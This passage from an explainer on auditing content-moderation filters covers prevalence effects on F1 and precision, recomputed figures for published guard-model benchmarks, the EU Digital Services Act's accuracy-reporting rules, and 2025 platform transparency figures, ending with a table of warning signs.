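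| 8. Benign users with a false flag in a month, per 100,000 | 9,600 | 33,100 |
| Harmful messages missed, per 100,000 messages | 500 | 10 |

The sample from group B contained only 14 veiled threats, too few to claim equal sensitivity to them across groups. The company should recalibrate the scores for each group before it applies a probability threshold. It should also publish net benefit at both ends of the threshold range, because net benefit in group B changes sign between them.

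Counts of people show a difference between the groups that the error rates don't. In this example, benign users send 10 messages a month in group A and 40 in group B. If errors are independent, about a third of benign users in group B and a tenth in group A get at least one false flag a month.

The report should also state the filter's version and cutoff, the sampling dates, and which people or models labelled the messages. If the company hasn't measured something, it should keep the row and write "not measured".

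### Auditing a ranking of guard models

Published comparisons rarely contain all of this, but readers can often reconstruct some of it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by their average F1 on three public test sets. The company partnered with NVIDIA, whose own guard models are in the ranking, and says it ran the analysis independently.

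The first thing to check is what counts as harm. The evaluators scored individual prompts, not chatbots' responses. ToxicChat consists of real prompts to a public chatbot demo, which people labelled for toxicity and attempts to bypass safeguards. XSTest consists of prompts written by hand, some unsafe and others harmless but alarming. Some guards applied their built-in policies, while others received a policy written by Artificial Analysis. The policy used for ShieldGemma covered more than the four types of harm the model is advertised as detecting. A low score can therefore result from a difference in policy as well as from poor detection.

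The next check is prevalence. The last column of this table gives the F1 of a hypothetical filter with a fixed sensitivity of 0.90 and a fixed false positive rate of 0.05.

| Data | Prompts | Share harmful | F1 of the same filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 450 | 44% | 0.92 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Not stated in the article | 0.89–0.93 if the share is 30–60% |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | About 7% | 0.70 |
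| Group B, for comparison | | 0.1% | 0.03 |

A filter's F1 can therefore drop by 0.22 from XSTest to ToxicChat without any change in the filter. Real guards show similar gaps. Choi and colleagues tested 12 prompt filters on both sets, and 11 had a lower F1 on ToxicChat. WildGuard scored 0.945 on XSTest and 0.707 on ToxicChat. A sensitivity of 0.96 and a false positive rate of 5.7% on both sets would produce those two scores. The same rates would produce WildGuard's published 0.887 on WildGuardTest only if about 22% of the prompts there were harmful. If the true share is much higher, WildGuard must make more errors on that set.

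Averaging the three F1 scores equally stops the large ToxicChat set from dominating, but it gives the other two sets two-thirds of the weight. Suppose a second filter has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.01. If WildGuardTest is 44% harmful, like XSTest, the first filter has the higher average F1 (0.85 to 0.83). It stays ahead if WildGuardTest's harmful share is anywhere from 30% to 60%. Yet in group B, the first filter would catch only 15 more harmful messages per 100,000 than the second and wrongly flag about 4,000 more benign ones, or 266 for each extra harmful message caught.

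Artificial Analysis also publishes sensitivity and specificity for each test set, and advises companies to choose based on which error is worse for them. For a company with ordinary chat traffic, specificity on ToxicChat is probably the better guide. XSTest's safe prompts are closer to what security researchers or doctors might send, but there are only 250 of them. If a guard wrongly flagged 12, the 95% interval for its false positive rate would run from 2.8% to 8.2%.

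### Recomputing precision for published guards

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 items, 54.7% of them harmful, in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published sensitivity, precision and share of harmful items, and the last two columns are calculated using Bayes' rule.

| Guard | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision on the benchmark | Precision at 5% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
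|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 0.84 | 46% | 69% | 8.8% | 0.18% |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.77 | 31% | 75% | 11.5% | 0.25% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.45 | 12% | 82% | 16.8% | 0.38% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by sensitivity because they consider a miss more serious than a false flag, which puts Qwen Guard first. A filter that flagged every message would rank even higher on this measure. In group B, 100 of every 100,000 messages are harmful. With these error rates, Qwen Guard would flag 84 of those 100, along with about 46,000 benign messages.

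These precision figures are a poor guide to precision on real traffic, though. The benchmark's safe items all come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and count as safe because another classifier, Perspective, gave them a toxicity score of 0.5 or less. Many are probably borderline, and some of the flags counted as false positives may be correct. A company would need to measure the false positive rate on its own benign messages before rejecting Qwen Guard.

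The benchmark also shows how the definition of harm can change F1. When Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity score needed to call an item unsafe from 0.3 to 0.7, the unsafe share fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen Guard's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.49. Its sensitivity rose from 0.71 to 0.92, and its implied false positive rate rose from about 25% to 59%. If sensitivity and the false positive rate had stayed the same, F1 would still have fallen to 0.57. The paper justifies its default cutoff of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there. F1 would be a bad reason for choosing a definition of harm, and for all five guards in the paper's table it peaks at 0.4.

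Qwen Guard sorts items into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its results depend even more on how the evaluator counts the controversial ones. Counting them as unsafe raises its sensitivity from 47% to 84% and lowers its precision from 89% to 69%. If they were counted as safe, it would rank tenth. An auditor should therefore ask how the evaluator converted each guard's output into a safe or unsafe label.

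The arithmetic is also worth checking. For 13 of the 14 guards, the paper's confusion matrices contain more false flags than its main results imply. ShieldGemma's matrix, for example, gives a false positive rate of about 26% instead of 12%. Only Qwen Guard's figures agree.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some of this reporting. Under Article 15(1)(e), online services must publish, at least once a year, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Most small firms are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months, and Article 42(2)(c) requires them to break these indicators down by official EU language.

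The Act doesn't define "accuracy". Wei and colleagues warned that platforms could choose whichever metric and test data suited them best, and pointed out that the draft reporting templates called only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". They proposed precision and recall (sensitivity) instead. They link precision to respect for freedom of expression, because each false flag acts against legitimate speech, and recall to protection against discrimination, because each miss leaves discriminatory content online.

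The final templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) require platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system, such as each classifier. Platforms must also describe how they calculated these figures and give a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. Where possible, they should describe how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories.

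This is a big improvement on accuracy alone, but comparing precision between languages would repeat the mistake of comparing it between groups A and B. The false positive rate would allow a fair comparison, but the templates include it only as an optional extra. They also have no separate fields for sample sizes or intervals. Their wording limits recall to "automatically removed content", although recall depends on the harmful content that nobody removed.

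### What platforms reported in 2026

The first reports in the new format cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined those of eight large platforms and tabulated their overall figures. Readers can use these to check what share of the evaluated items broke the rules. Misses make up π(1 − T) of all items, where T is recall, and false flags make up πT(1 − precision)/precision. Together they equal one minus accuracy, so

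π = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − T + T × (1 − precision)/precision]

The last column applies this formula, assuming that all three figures describe the same items.

| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
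| X | 7 languages | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | By country | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | By country | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible (over 100%) |
| YouTube, user content | By country | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | By country | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |
| Pinterest | None | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |

(The shares for Facebook and Instagram assume that Meta rounded accuracy to the nearest percent. Rounding also makes the figures for LinkedIn and Pinterest approximate.)

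The platforms clearly evaluated very different sets of items or used different definitions, so ranking them by precision or recall would be meaningless. Snapchat's three figures can't come from the same items. On YouTube, automated moderation of user content apparently caught about 1 in 670 violations, yet its accuracy was 98.9%, the same as if it had flagged nothing. Either these systems miss nearly all violations, or YouTube calculated recall in an unusual way.

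TikTok's high recall probably doesn't mean it finds 94% of harmful content. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the company says automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed accurate. These figures match the recall and precision in the table. The 93.8% therefore looks like automation's share of the violations TikTok found, which would explain why almost all of the evaluated items were violations. Violations that neither people nor software noticed wouldn't lower that figure.

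Coverage by language is also too incomplete for most comparisons. Only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues count LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by language, but later say it reported by country. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content, so it used countries as a proxy. Country figures can't separate French from Dutch speakers in Belgium, for example.

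Even the basic counts are uncertain. Platforms must also submit each moderation decision to a public EU database, whose totals should match the reports. YouTube's report lists 29.95 million actions that it took against user content on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database has 0.17 million. Facebook's totals are much closer, at 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database.

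An error rate can look large or small depending on its denominator. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which Meta publishes voluntarily, gives mistaken removals as about 1 in 10 removals and also as fewer than 1 in 1,000 pieces of content. Both can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. The first figure matters to someone whose post was removed, and the second is close to the false positive rate. The second can still represent many mistakes, because Meta's users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

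Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement at the end of June 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These are global averages, so they can't show whether mistakes affect speakers of some languages more than speakers of others.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy, few true flags | Harm is rare and benign items dominate | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
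| F1 is lower wherever harm is rarer | Prevalence differs between groups | Sensitivity and false positive rate by group |
| Sensitivity near 100%, no sampling of unflagged items | Evaluators counted only the harm that they had already found | Random sample of unflagged items |
| Falling flag rate presented as fewer errors | Less harm, more misses or different traffic | Old and new versions on the same labelled items |
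| High precision on a half-harmful test set | The test set contains far more harm than real traffic | Precision at each group's prevalence |
| Accuracy, precision and recall imply an impossible prevalence | The figures describe different items or use different definitions | Counts of true flags, false flags and misses |
| Very low calibration error where harm is rare | Unflagged items dominate the average | Observed-to-expected ratio, and labels near the threshold |
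| Equal false positive rates, unequal complaints | One group writes more, or errors fall on a few users | Number of benign users flagged, and how often |
| Errors given only as a share of all content | Most content was never close to being flagged | Precision, and the number of wrong removals |
| A group looks worse after a change in policy or labelling | The definition of harm changed | Relabel a sample under one set of rules |
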